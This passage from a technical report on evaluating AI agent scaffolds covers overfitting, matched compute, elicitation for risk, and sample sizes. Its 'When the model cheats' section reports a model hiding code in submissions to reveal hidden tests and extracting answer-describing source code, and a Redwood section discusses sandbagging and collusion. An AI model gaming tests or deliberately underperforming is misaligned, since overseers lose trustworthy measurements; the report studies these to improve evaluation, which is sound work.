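T is the old design's gain from extra compute, and O is the drop in the new design's score when its shortcuts are removed. G is the rest of the gain, which may include real improvement. The three parts always add up to the whole gain, because (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C) = D − A.

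One of the results concerns Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on SWE-bench Verified. The search method was Meta-Harness, in which a stronger model rewrites the scaffold's code. The evolved scaffold made 1.44 times as many model calls as the initial one, so Ding and colleagues raised the baseline from pass@2 to pass@3. They also disabled a rule that warned the model when its patch added 12 or more lines or deleted eight or more. They attribute 23% of the gain to O, 23% to T and 54% to G. With 48 search tasks, those shares fit a gain of 13 tasks:

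| System | Tasks solved, relative to the initial scaffold | Part of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| A: initial scaffold | 0 | – |
| B: initial scaffold, matched compute | +3 | T = 3 |
| C: evolved scaffold, shortcut disabled | +10 | G = 7 |
| D: evolved scaffold | +13 | O = 3 |

The seven tasks in G come from changes such as a notice to the model when an edit command leaves every file unchanged. Without the notice, small models can easily miss the failed edit and submit an empty fix.

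These numbers are rough. If we assume a within-task variance of 0.10, as in earlier sections, the difference between two scores on 48 tasks has a standard error of about 3 tasks. The full gain of 13 tasks is about four standard errors and the gain of 7 is a little over two, but the true value of either gain of 3 could easily be zero.

### Who decides what counts as a shortcut?

An AI agent does most of the analysis, following written instructions. It first runs a paired significance test and stops if the gain could be noise. Otherwise it builds the baseline with matched compute, searches the evolved scaffold for code or instructions that depend on the benchmark, and disables them. A person reviews how the agent matched compute and whether the evidence justifies disabling each part.

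The second decision can be difficult. Ding and colleagues count the rule about patch size as overfitting because its thresholds came from the search tasks and could discourage a valid larger patch elsewhere. They had also restricted the tasks to ones that can be resolved within an hour, so short fixes are probably more common there than in everyday maintenance. But most programmers would agree that a bug fix should usually be short. An analyst who accepted the rule as general advice for that reason would move its three tasks from O to G, raising G's share of the gain from 54% to 77%.

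Ding and colleagues call O a lower bound on overfitting and G an upper bound on improvement that generalises, since any shortcut that nobody notices stays in G. But both bounds depend on the analyst disabling only shortcuts. If disabling a rule also breaks useful code nearby, O will be too large and G too small.

### The averages depend on the benchmarks

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 settings, each a combination of model, benchmark and search method. The 11 models were nine open Qwen models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Sixteen settings used Meta-Harness and three used AHE, the method that Wang and colleagues tested. The other six used a method that Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SkillOpt*. That method edits only a skill, a document of instructions that the scaffold adds to the prompt.

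In the 21 settings where the gain was significant, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of it, extra compute for 14% and G for the remaining 32%. These averages differ greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting (O) | Extra compute (T) | Remainder (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text game) | 6 | 88.7% | 0% | 11.3% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice maths) | 7 | 82.6% | 7.0% | 10.4% |
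| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 74.7% | 25.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 4.6% | 5.8% | 89.6% |
| All settings | 21 | 54.0% | 14.4% | 31.6% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 settings and nearly all the overfitting. Ding and colleagues report that O and T together exceed half the gain in 14 settings. Twelve of those are on ALFWorld or LiveMath, two on CREATE and none on SWE-bench. If each benchmark counted equally, the averages would be 44%, 22% and 34%. A study with more software tasks would have found much less overfitting, so the 54% is a poor guide to scaffold evolution in general.

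Extra compute accounts for a large share of the gain on CREATE because the benchmark rewards many valid and varied answers, so a scaffold can raise its score by asking the model again. Meta-Harness produced a scaffold that makes 20 calls per question, first with six prompts and then with 14 more. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the initial scaffold achieved 49% of the evolved scaffold's gain when given the same compute. In another setting, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the initial scaffold did better than the evolved one at equal compute.

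### A program that never calls the model

The most extreme ALFWorld scaffold is a 503-line program that never calls a language model. The search was meant to improve an agent based on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, but replaced it with this program. The program has a table of likely places for each object (for a mug, the coffee machine, a countertop, a cabinet or a shelf) and a rule for each kind of chore: heat things in the microwave, cool them in the fridge, clean them in the sink. It reads the game's text by looking for fixed strings.

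This program won 112 of the 120 held-out games (93.3%). A team that saw only that score would have concluded that the improvement generalised. The test was also stricter than a random split. The 50 search games covered three kinds of chore in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. Of the 120 held-out games, 75 involved other kinds of chore and 20 took place in bedrooms. But the simulator has the same objects and rules in every game, so the program's table and rules still worked. Ding and colleagues attribute the whole gain to overfitting.

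The program includes a rule for cooling, although none of the search games required the player to cool anything. Ding and colleagues suspect that the stronger model that wrote the program already knew ALFWorld, a well-known benchmark. In the decision table from the second section, the designer rather than the small model supplied everything here.

ALFWorld comes with a hand-coded expert, so unsurprisingly an ordinary program can play it. *Prior-as-Skill* (2026) describes skills based on that expert's steps. An agent using Qwen3-VL-8B won 48.5% of unseen games with a list of the steps in its prompt, and 32.8% without a skill. So knowing the procedure is a large part of doing well on the benchmark.

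A household robot arguably should know what a microwave is for. SkillOpt wrote much the same knowledge in plain English for Qwen3.5-4B, which still had to choose every action itself. Ding and colleagues attributed 44% of the resulting gain to overfitting and 56% to G. The 503-line program is less likely than SkillOpt's text to be useful elsewhere, since a small change in the game's wording could break its string matching.

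### An answer that is always correct

*LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, "LiveMath" for short, that turns theorems from recent papers into questions with five options. To stop models from plugging each option into the question to see which one fits, He and colleagues replaced the correct option in some questions with the sentence "One of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven." With this change, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 43.5% to 17.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

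The replacement prevented one shortcut but created another, because He and colleagues inserted the sentence only where it was the right answer. Anyone who notices this pattern can choose that sentence without reading the question.

The sentence appears in 21 of the 35 search questions, and all three search methods found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the sentence and returns that option before calling the model. SkillOpt made the option the default answer in its skill, and AHE added an instruction about it to the prompt. Ding and colleagues attribute 91% of the Meta-Harness gain with Qwen3.5-0.8B to overfitting and 9% to compute. They attribute all of the AHE gain with the far stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to overfitting.

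As on ALFWorld, the held-out questions came from the same source and had the same flaw. With the Meta-Harness scaffold, Qwen3.5-0.8B got 53 of 53 held-out questions right when the sentence appeared and 22 of 71 when it didn't, for a total of 75 of 124, or 60%. A program that picked the sentence wherever it appeared and guessed otherwise would average 54% without using a model.

SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a separate validation set. This check could not screen out edits that use the pattern, because the option is always correct in the validation set too. Yang and colleagues report that SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5 from 37.6% to 66.9% on held-out LiveMath questions. Ding and colleagues did not analyse that run, so we don't know whether its skill used the pattern. The pattern is common enough to affect the score, since 43% of the held-out questions contain the sentence.

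Gains from a shortcut can also hide losses on other questions. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 with an automatically written skill on the same 124 questions. Its score rose by 6.6 points on the 53 questions with the sentence and fell by 4.9 points on the other 71, so the average hardly changed. HDA would miss this case because it examines only scaffolds with a significant overall gain.

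### What held-out and validation scores did achieve

Outside ALFWorld, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the gain on the search set in 13 of 15 settings, and less than half as large in eight. In four settings, the evolved scaffold did worse than the initial one on held-out tasks.

Another search method appears to transfer much better. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* reports gains of 9 to 15.5 points on sealed tests in seven domains, or 86% to 147% of the gains in training. Fixed code does all the measurement and significance testing, which should make the method less likely to select candidates that scored well by chance. But the ALFWorld gains were also nearly as large on held-out games, so a gain that persists on held-out tests could still come from a shortcut that works throughout the benchmark.

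Ding and colleagues also tested whether a validation set would have led to better choices. In each of the 16 Meta-Harness settings, they kept the scaffold with the best search score and the one with the best validation score, then ran both on the held-out tasks. The designer saw each candidate's overall validation score but no individual results.

Choosing by validation score raised the average held-out score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench and 8.0 on ALFWorld. On LiveMath it added only 0.8 points, as we would expect when the validation questions contain the same shortcut. On CREATE it slightly lowered the score. It helped in ten settings and hurt in six, which could easily be chance, though the average gain on SWE-bench equals about four of its 50 held-out tasks.

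LiveMath's validation set has only 18 questions, so a single answer changes the score by almost 6 points. *WikiSkill* (2026), which uses the same split, warns that such small sets can make the decision to accept an edit noisy.

Ding and colleagues point out that validation did not close the gap. In 14 of the 16 settings, the held-out gain of the scaffold chosen by validation was still smaller than the best search-set gain. This comparison overstates the remaining problem, because the best search score is high partly through luck, and the held-out tasks on ALFWorld and CREATE were designed to include new kinds of problem.

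### Luck can end up in the remainder

Three of the five SWE-bench settings have no detected shortcut and no extra compute, so G is 100% of the gain. In two of the three, with Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the evolved scaffold did worse than the initial one on held-out tasks. Their search-set gains were small, four out of 48 tasks in one case and six in the other.

Picking the best of several scaffolds could produce gains of this size by luck. In the best-of-20 calculation from the section on overfitting, which allows only for run-to-run noise, the best of 20 equally good scaffolds would score about four tasks too high on a 48-task test. HDA has no separate part for this excess, so all of it goes to G when the analyst finds no shortcut and no extra compute.

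The significance test doesn't solve the problem, because it compares the winner with the initial scaffold as if the team had tried only one candidate. Even if the team had tried only one, the evidence for the smaller gain would be weak. If each task counts once, and four tasks changed from failure to success while none changed from success to failure, a one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 1/16, or about 6%.

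The held-out losses may also be partly noise. With 50 tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6 points under the usual assumption. Rerunning the selected scaffold on the search tasks before dividing the gain would at least remove the benefit of lucky runs.

### The order of subtraction changes the answer

HDA adds compute to the initial scaffold and removes shortcuts from the evolved one. It could have done the reverse and reached different shares. Suppose the initial scaffold gets 30% of a benchmark's questions right, or 40% if it votes over several answers. The evolved scaffold also votes, but it has a shortcut that gives the right answer to 60% of the questions. Voting gets 40% of the remaining questions right, so the evolved scaffold scores 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76%, a gain of 46 points.

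| Order | Compute | Shortcut | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add voting first, then the shortcut (as in HDA) | 10 points | 36 points | 0 |
| Add the shortcut first, then voting | 4 points | 42 points | 0 |

Voting adds 10 points without the shortcut but 4 with it, because it then helps only on the questions the shortcut doesn't solve. Extra compute therefore accounts for either 22% or 9% of the same gain, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

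An interaction between scaffold and compute can also inflate G. Suppose the initial scaffold loses track of its work after an hour, so running it longer doesn't help, while the evolved scaffold keeps notes and benefits from a second hour. T is then zero, and the whole gain is counted in G, even though it depends on both the notes and the extra compute.

Such interactions are common in agents. Jin and colleagues ran almost 0.9 million attempts with different combinations of model, skill and scaffold. They tried to predict each combination's score from the others, first by adding up separate effects and then by also allowing pairs of factors to interact. Allowing interactions improved the predictions on seven of eight benchmarks and raised the average share of variation explained from 73% to 81%. Separate effects still explained most of the variation, much as Ge and colleagues had found on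 public leaderboards, but an 8-point difference is enough to distort how a single gain is attributed.

Another example, from the original AHE experiments, is weaker evidence of interactions between scaffold components than BestHub's summary, *Can Harnesses Self‑Evolve?*, suggests. According to the summary, three components of the evolved scaffold added 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points when the researchers tested each one alone in the initial scaffold. The complete scaffold gained 7.3 points, and BestHub attributes the shortfall from the combined 11.1 to interactions. However, the new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points when tested alone. Including it reduces the expected total to 8.8, and the remaining difference of 1.5 points could be noise.

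### Matching compute is not exact either

On SWE-bench, the baseline's extra compute is spent on extra attempts, scored by pass@k. In the Qwen3-4B example, the third attempt helps only because the hidden tests can be used to identify a success. If an evolved scaffold made five times as many calls, the same rule would change the baseline's score from pass@2 to pass@10, which would depend heavily on this perfect selection. A user without the tests would gain less from the extra attempts, as experiments by Wang and colleagues showed. For that user, T may be too large and G too small, so G is not a strict upper bound on improvement.

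Rounding up the number of baseline runs can also overstate how much of a gain comes from compute. On CREATE, the AHE scaffold raised the average number of calls per question from 1.04 to 2.46. Ding and colleagues compared it with three runs of the initial scaffold, which would make about 3.1 calls. They attribute 75% of the gain to compute, but that share would be somewhat lower if the baseline had made only 2.46 calls.

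For SkillOpt, T is zero because a new skill adds no model calls. But the model must read the skill and may write more because of it. Jin and colleagues found that skills from SkillOpt nearly doubled the total number of tokens in a typical comparison. Their skills came from a different model, so the figure doesn't apply directly, but it suggests that matching tokens instead of calls would show a compute effect for SkillOpt as well.

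Ding and colleagues also cap the share of a gain attributed to compute at 100%. On CREATE, the initial scaffold beat the evolved one at equal compute, so T was larger than the whole gain and G was negative. With the cap, this setting appears as 100% compute and 0% remainder, which hides that the evolved scaffold used its compute less well than the initial one. The averages give a gain of four tasks the same weight as a very large gain on ALFWorld.

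### The remainder is not the same as new capability

Even a perfect version of HDA would not separate a better prompt from a new ability, because G includes both. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, G was 94% of the gain on SWE-bench. The evolved scaffold detected replies that the program reading the model's commands could not parse. This could help with any software task, but the model may already have been able to fix the bugs in the benchmark.

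The format of an answer alone can change a score a great deal. One task in the study by Jin and colleagues was to answer questions about a passage, and the grader required an exact match. In a minimal scaffold, an 18-word instruction to reply with the shortest phrase from the passage raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B by 66 points. The same instruction added only 2 points in a scaffold that already enforced a standard answer format and returned errors to the model. When Jin and colleagues regraded the original replies to accept a correct answer anywhere in the text, 96% passed. HDA would probably assign almost all of the 66 points to G, because the instruction contains no answers and makes no extra calls. By this report's definitions, the gain is plainly elicitation.

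The opposite can happen when a skill moves to another model. A skill that SkillOpt had optimised on Qwen3.5-9B cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a question-answering benchmark from 62.0% to 13.6%. The share of replies that contained a correct answer fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%, but the model had filled its answer field with a worksheet of facts.

Other gains in G are harder to classify. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise its own skill for spreadsheet tasks after seeing its failed attempts. Its score on the held-out test rose from 50.2% to 85.8%. Repeated sampling with the original skill scored 31 points lower, even when a perfect judge picked the best attempt. The gain also persisted when Liu and colleagues reworded the tasks, added irrelevant material and changed the required output.

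Little of this gain seems to come from extra compute or memorised tasks, and no stronger model wrote the skill. The coverage test indicates that the original system rarely or never solved many of the tasks within its budget. But GPT-5.5 wrote the new instructions itself, so they may have reminded it of methods it already knew, or recorded facts about the task that it could learn only from the failures. To find out which, a researcher would have to remove the instructions one at a time, see which tasks fail again, and check whether the model can supply the missing instruction without having seen those failures.

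## Which evaluation design fits which purpose?

Fully explaining the spreadsheet gain would take many more runs, each with one instruction removed. Whether that is worth doing depends on the decision the evaluation is for. A company that works with spreadsheets only needs to know whether the gain holds on its own files and what it costs. A government that asks whether a model could help someone attack a power grid has to worry more about a score that is too low.

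*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to decide an evaluation's purpose first, because every later choice depends on it.

| Decision | Suitable comparison | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | All models in one general scaffold, with a stated budget | Crediting a model with its scaffold's advantage |
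| Which product should we buy? | Each model in the scaffold its customers use, on the buyer's tasks | Paying for a gain that disappears in use |
| Is the new scaffold better? | The same model, with matched compute, held-out tasks and a transfer test | Mistaking compute or overfitting for better design |
| How dangerous could the model be? | The strongest system a plausible misuser could build | Missing an ability |

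### Comparing models

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always score every model's outputs in the same way, but how strictly they standardise prompts and generation settings should depend on their aim. If a prompt suits a model badly, the results are little evidence of what that model could do with a better one.

One general scaffold is usually the best compromise for ranking models, but it can still mislead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, would have looked almost useless if tested only in OpenCode. Adding a second general scaffold as a precaution takes fairly little extra work. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should report both rankings, because an average would hide the disagreement. The budget can also change the ranking, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models under the same protocol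 over a wide range of budgets.

### Why compute matters for danger

Misusers can choose any scaffold, so a model that fails in a poor scaffold may still succeed for them in a better one. If the successes in a test are genuine, a score from a single scaffold is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

A researcher who studies scaffold design wants to subtract the effect of extra compute, but someone who assesses risk should count it, because a hacker needs only one successful break-in and can usually see whether an attempt worked. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with chance p, the average cost of a success is c/p. At $10 per attempt and a 1% chance, that is $1,000, which many criminals could afford. A better scaffold that raised the chance to 10% and the cost per attempt to $30 would lower the average to $300. The attack is feasible with either scaffold, even though the first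 adds no ability to the model.

McFadyen and colleagues found that token budgets strongly affect performance in capture-the-flag exercises, where an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models they tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. They point out that results at high budgets show what well-funded attackers could achieve, while results at low budgets show what almost anyone could achieve.

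*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators should match their elicitation effort to the skill of the attacker they have in mind. A cheap evaluation may systematically underestimate the danger from a well-funded attacker. A test with one person in one session may also miss what an organisation could do by dividing the work among its members over several sessions.

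### METR's elicitation guidelines

Evaluators can't try everything that attackers might try later. METR's example guidelines from 2024 describe how to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. The evaluator first gives the model basic fine-tuning, good tools and the best available scaffold, then sorts its failures on a development set by how easily someone could fix them.

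- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The scaffold may have cut off the instructions by accident, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason incorrectly about a difficult technical concept.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix that could do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less will make more mistakes on other tasks.

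The evaluator tries to fix all three kinds of failure (spurious, real and tradeoff) on the development set, then runs the test set. If a test run fails spuriously, the evaluator may fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Real failures on the test set still count as failures. The evaluator can either fix tradeoff failures on the test set too, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set and accept any that remain.

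These rules would be far too generous for a team that wants to prove its scaffold is better. They make sense for assessing risk because an outsider could quickly fix a formatting bug. METR also worried that a developer might want its model to look safe, so the guidelines do not let evaluators lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. An evaluator who suspects that a success came from a faulty task may change and rerun the task only if it has a clear bug or a new human test shows that it has become much easier.

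Overfitting can also make a model look weaker than it is. If a scaffold fits the development tasks too closely, its special rules may hurt performance on the test set. When the development score is much higher than the test score, METR suggests trying a less closely fitted agent to see whether it does better.

METR proposes two checks on the whole procedure. One is to run it on a reference model whose abilities the evaluator already knows. The other is to run it on a password-locked model, trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Good elicitation should recover the hidden ability without the password.

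METR had not run a full evaluation with this method when it published the guidelines, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. The sorting also depends on judgement, much as the choice of shortcuts does in Ding and colleagues' method. Two evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether an agent that gives up early has an easily corrected habit or a real weakness.

### What people could do, and what the model might do

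Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could make a model do through prompting, scaffolding or further training. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if inputs in real use bring out dangerous behaviour not seen in tests.

For the first purpose, a red team plays the part of people who might misuse the model. The argument works if the team is at least as capable as those people. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors outnumber the likely attackers, each is probably more skilled, and both groups can read the same published research on scaffolds.

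The argument is weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download. No red team can replace the whole research community, which will keep inventing better scaffolds after the release. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond if the model has become more dangerous. A developer that releases the weights can still forecast improvements, but it can't withdraw the model.

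For the second purpose, a better scaffold may not help, because a model could sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test) in every scaffold. Redwood discusses fine-tuning the model on some dangerous tasks to remove this behaviour, then testing it on others. If the training and test tasks are very similar, the training may teach the model a skill it did not have, but if they differ, the model may sandbag only on the test tasks. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into two groups of five, and the only task about colluding with other models lands in the test group. A low score on that task could still be due to sandbagging, because the training never covered collusion.

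So the separation that guards against overfitting can leave sandbagging undetected. When Redwood published its post, it considered models barely capable of such deception, but that assumption is less safe now. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that the model had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, though this doesn't show that it sandbagged.

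### False alarms

Strong elicitation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes an elicitation procedure by two rates: the chance that it produces the dangerous result when the model has the ability (q₁), and the chance that it does so when the model lacks the ability (q₀). If the rates are equal, the result is no evidence of whether the model has the ability.

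An alarm multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by q₁/q₀. Suppose the evaluators start with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Procedure (invented rates) | q₁ | q₀ | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound scaffold | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Overfitted scaffold | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |

The overfitted scaffold might direct the model to where designers of hacking tests usually put the hidden text, so the model often finds it without breaking in. An alarm is then weak evidence that the model is dangerous, although the absence of an alarm is still reassuring. A team that looked only at how often the procedure detects dangerous models would prefer this worse scaffold, and could delay a harmless release or spend money on unnecessary safeguards.

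To estimate q₁, evaluators need a reference model known to have the ability. They can estimate q₀ in the same way with a model that lacks it. Both estimates may be wrong for the model under test, especially if it behaves differently when a task looks like a test.

### When is a specialised scaffold a fair stand-in for a misuser?

A determined misuser has no reason to build a general agent. Someone who wants to attack one kind of router, for example, will collect manuals, known weaknesses and specialized tools for it. Evaluators who insisted on a general scaffold would therefore underestimate the danger. The main question is whether the misuser could get whatever the scaffold's designer used.

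Evaluators might develop an attack scaffold on 20 practice routers and test it on 20 new ones. The scaffold can fairly include a list of the manufacturer's common configuration mistakes, because an attacker could compile one, but not the location of the exercise's hidden text, because real routers have no such text. An attacker can often buy a router and test attacks on it, so repeated tuning is realistic. It is less realistic for an attack that allows only one attempt, because the attacker would get much less feedback.

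The scaffold also shouldn't be able to complete the task without the model. The 503-line program that played ALFWorld without calling a model would have scored the same with any model. A dangerous scaffold like that would be alarming, but releasing a new model wouldn't add to the danger. Evaluators can check for this by running the same scaffold with an older model that anyone can already download. If the older model does equally well, the danger comes mostly from the scaffold and its designer's knowledge.

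### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has the most detailed official requirements on elicitation. Independent experts drafted it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its safety chapter asks signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they test models for systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. They must try to avoid underestimating the model or being deceived by it, for instance by adapting its compute, scaffold and tools, and by fine-tuning it.

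Under the code, a company's elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could manage. It must also match the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. A company that plans to sell a model inside a coding agent therefore can't rely on tests of the model without scaffolds or tools.

The code defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model to measure the full range of what is likely attainable. This is broader than bringing out an existing ability, since fine-tuning may add a new one. The code is also meant to prevent overestimates. The European Commission lists large samples, adequate statistical power, repeated runs under different conditions, and separate training and test data among the signs of a sound evaluation.

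The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Companies must also provide enough compute for long and repeated runs, and enough engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower the score. The appendix on evaluations does not specify how many tokens or dollars would match a given attacker's resources.

Companies' own rules can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that one framework ties elicitation resources to those of likely attackers but gives too little detail on what those resources are. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported methods with the code. It records flexible token limits in some cyber tests and pass@5 scores in some weapons tests. These details help, but readers also need to know how many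 tokens each attempt could use.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that weak elicitation or overfitting can lead evaluators to misjudge a model. It asks them to record every change they make while refining a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. The Network largely leaves problems specific to testing agents to other guidance, including a draft from the American standards agency NIST. NIST opened that draft for public comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is voluntary guidance that covers both language models and agents.

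### When the model cheats

A score can also rise because the model cheats, which is separate from new capability, elicitation and overfitting. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

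| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

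The usual checks would miss score gains that come from cheating. A model can cheat even if no developer fitted the scaffold to the tasks, and a baseline with equal compute may cheat as well. Held-out tasks won't reveal an exploit if they have the same weakness. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so one scaffold could beat another just because its instructions discourage cheating less. Evaluators therefore need to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones, use the same rule for scoring runs with cheating under both scaffolds, and show how the result changes under other rules.

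An evaluator of cyber risk shouldn't just discard runs in which a model cheated, because a model that finds a weakness in a test environment has shown some skill at finding weaknesses, even if it hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure.

### A design for testing a new scaffold

The order of the checks matters when a team claims to have built a better scaffold, because choices made after seeing the final results can bias those results.

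1. Fix the claim. The team names the model, the kind of task, the baseline, the resource to match and the smallest gain worth having. It also chooses the transfer benchmark and decides how to score cheating.
2. Split the tasks. One set is for developing the scaffold, another for choosing among versions and a third for the final test. If the claim covers new websites or software projects, the split has to separate those too.
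3. Freeze the scaffold, including its prompts, tools, stored memory and model settings. If the scaffold normally learns from one task to the next, the team freezes the learning procedure and states what it may carry over.
4. Log resources for every run of both systems, along with the cost of the search and the number of abandoned versions.
5. Run the matched baseline on the final tasks. The baseline needs a fair amount of tuning on the development tasks and the same access to test results. General scaffolds like the ones METR compared with Claude Code and Codex are a good standard.
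6. Disable suspected shortcuts. Someone outside the team should list them before anyone sees the final scores. The team then runs the scaffold with and without them and reports both results.
7. Test transfer by running the frozen scaffold and the baseline on the benchmark chosen in the first step. A claim about models in general also needs a second model.
8. Report intervals for the differences between the two systems, calculated task by task, along with the resources each one used.

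If a tool crashes during the final test, the team can repair it for both systems, rerun both and publish the old and new results. It shouldn't repair only its own system's failures, although METR's guidelines allow this when the aim is to bound danger. An evaluator with that aim can skip the matched baseline, but still needs to specify the claim, separate the tasks and look for shortcuts.

### How many tasks does the final test need?

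Suppose the team runs the baseline and the new scaffold once on each task. The difference on a task is +1 if only the new scaffold succeeds, −1 if only the baseline succeeds and 0 if both succeed or both fail. If d is the share of tasks on which exactly one succeeds, and δ is the true gap between their success rates, the variance of the difference is d − δ².

The team wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. For that, the true gap has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The number of tasks is therefore

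n = 2.80² × (d − δ²) / δ².

If the gap is 5 percentage points and the two systems get different results on 20% of tasks, n = 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.0025)/0.0025, or about 620 tasks. The results would differ on about 124 of those tasks, and the new scaffold would typically succeed on 78 and fail on 46.

| Systems disagree on | 3-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of tasks | 1,300 tasks | 460 tasks | 110 tasks |
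| 20% of tasks | 1,730 tasks | 620 tasks | 150 tasks |
| 30% of tasks | 2,610 tasks | 930 tasks | 230 tasks |

Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest gap that a fixed number of tasks can detect:

δ = √(7.84d / (n + 7.84)).

If two systems disagree on 20% of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the smallest gain the comparison can reliably detect is about 13 points. To gain that much, the new scaffold would have to win roughly 15 of the 18 tasks on which the systems disagree. Most of the gains in the transfer studies were smaller than this, so a non-significant result on 89 tasks is weak evidence that a scaffold doesn't help.

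Disagreement on 20% of tasks is probably a low estimate for two different scaffolds. With the within-task variance of 0.10 assumed in earlier sections, even two runs of the same scaffold would disagree on 2 × 0.10 = 20% of tasks.

Repeated runs reduce this kind of noise. If the team ran each scaffold five times per task and the gain were the same on every task, it could detect a 5-point gain with about 125 tasks, or a gain of about 6 points with 89. But a scaffold that helps on some tasks and hurts on others adds variation that reruns can't remove.

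Splitting a small benchmark leaves even fewer tasks for the final test. If a team develops its scaffold on 50 of the 89 tasks and tests it once on the other 39, it can detect only gaps of at least about 18 points. Even an 18-point gap would be detectable only if the new scaffold solved almost every task on which the two scaffolds' results differed. The team may do better to develop the scaffold on a different benchmark and keep all 89 tasks for the final test.
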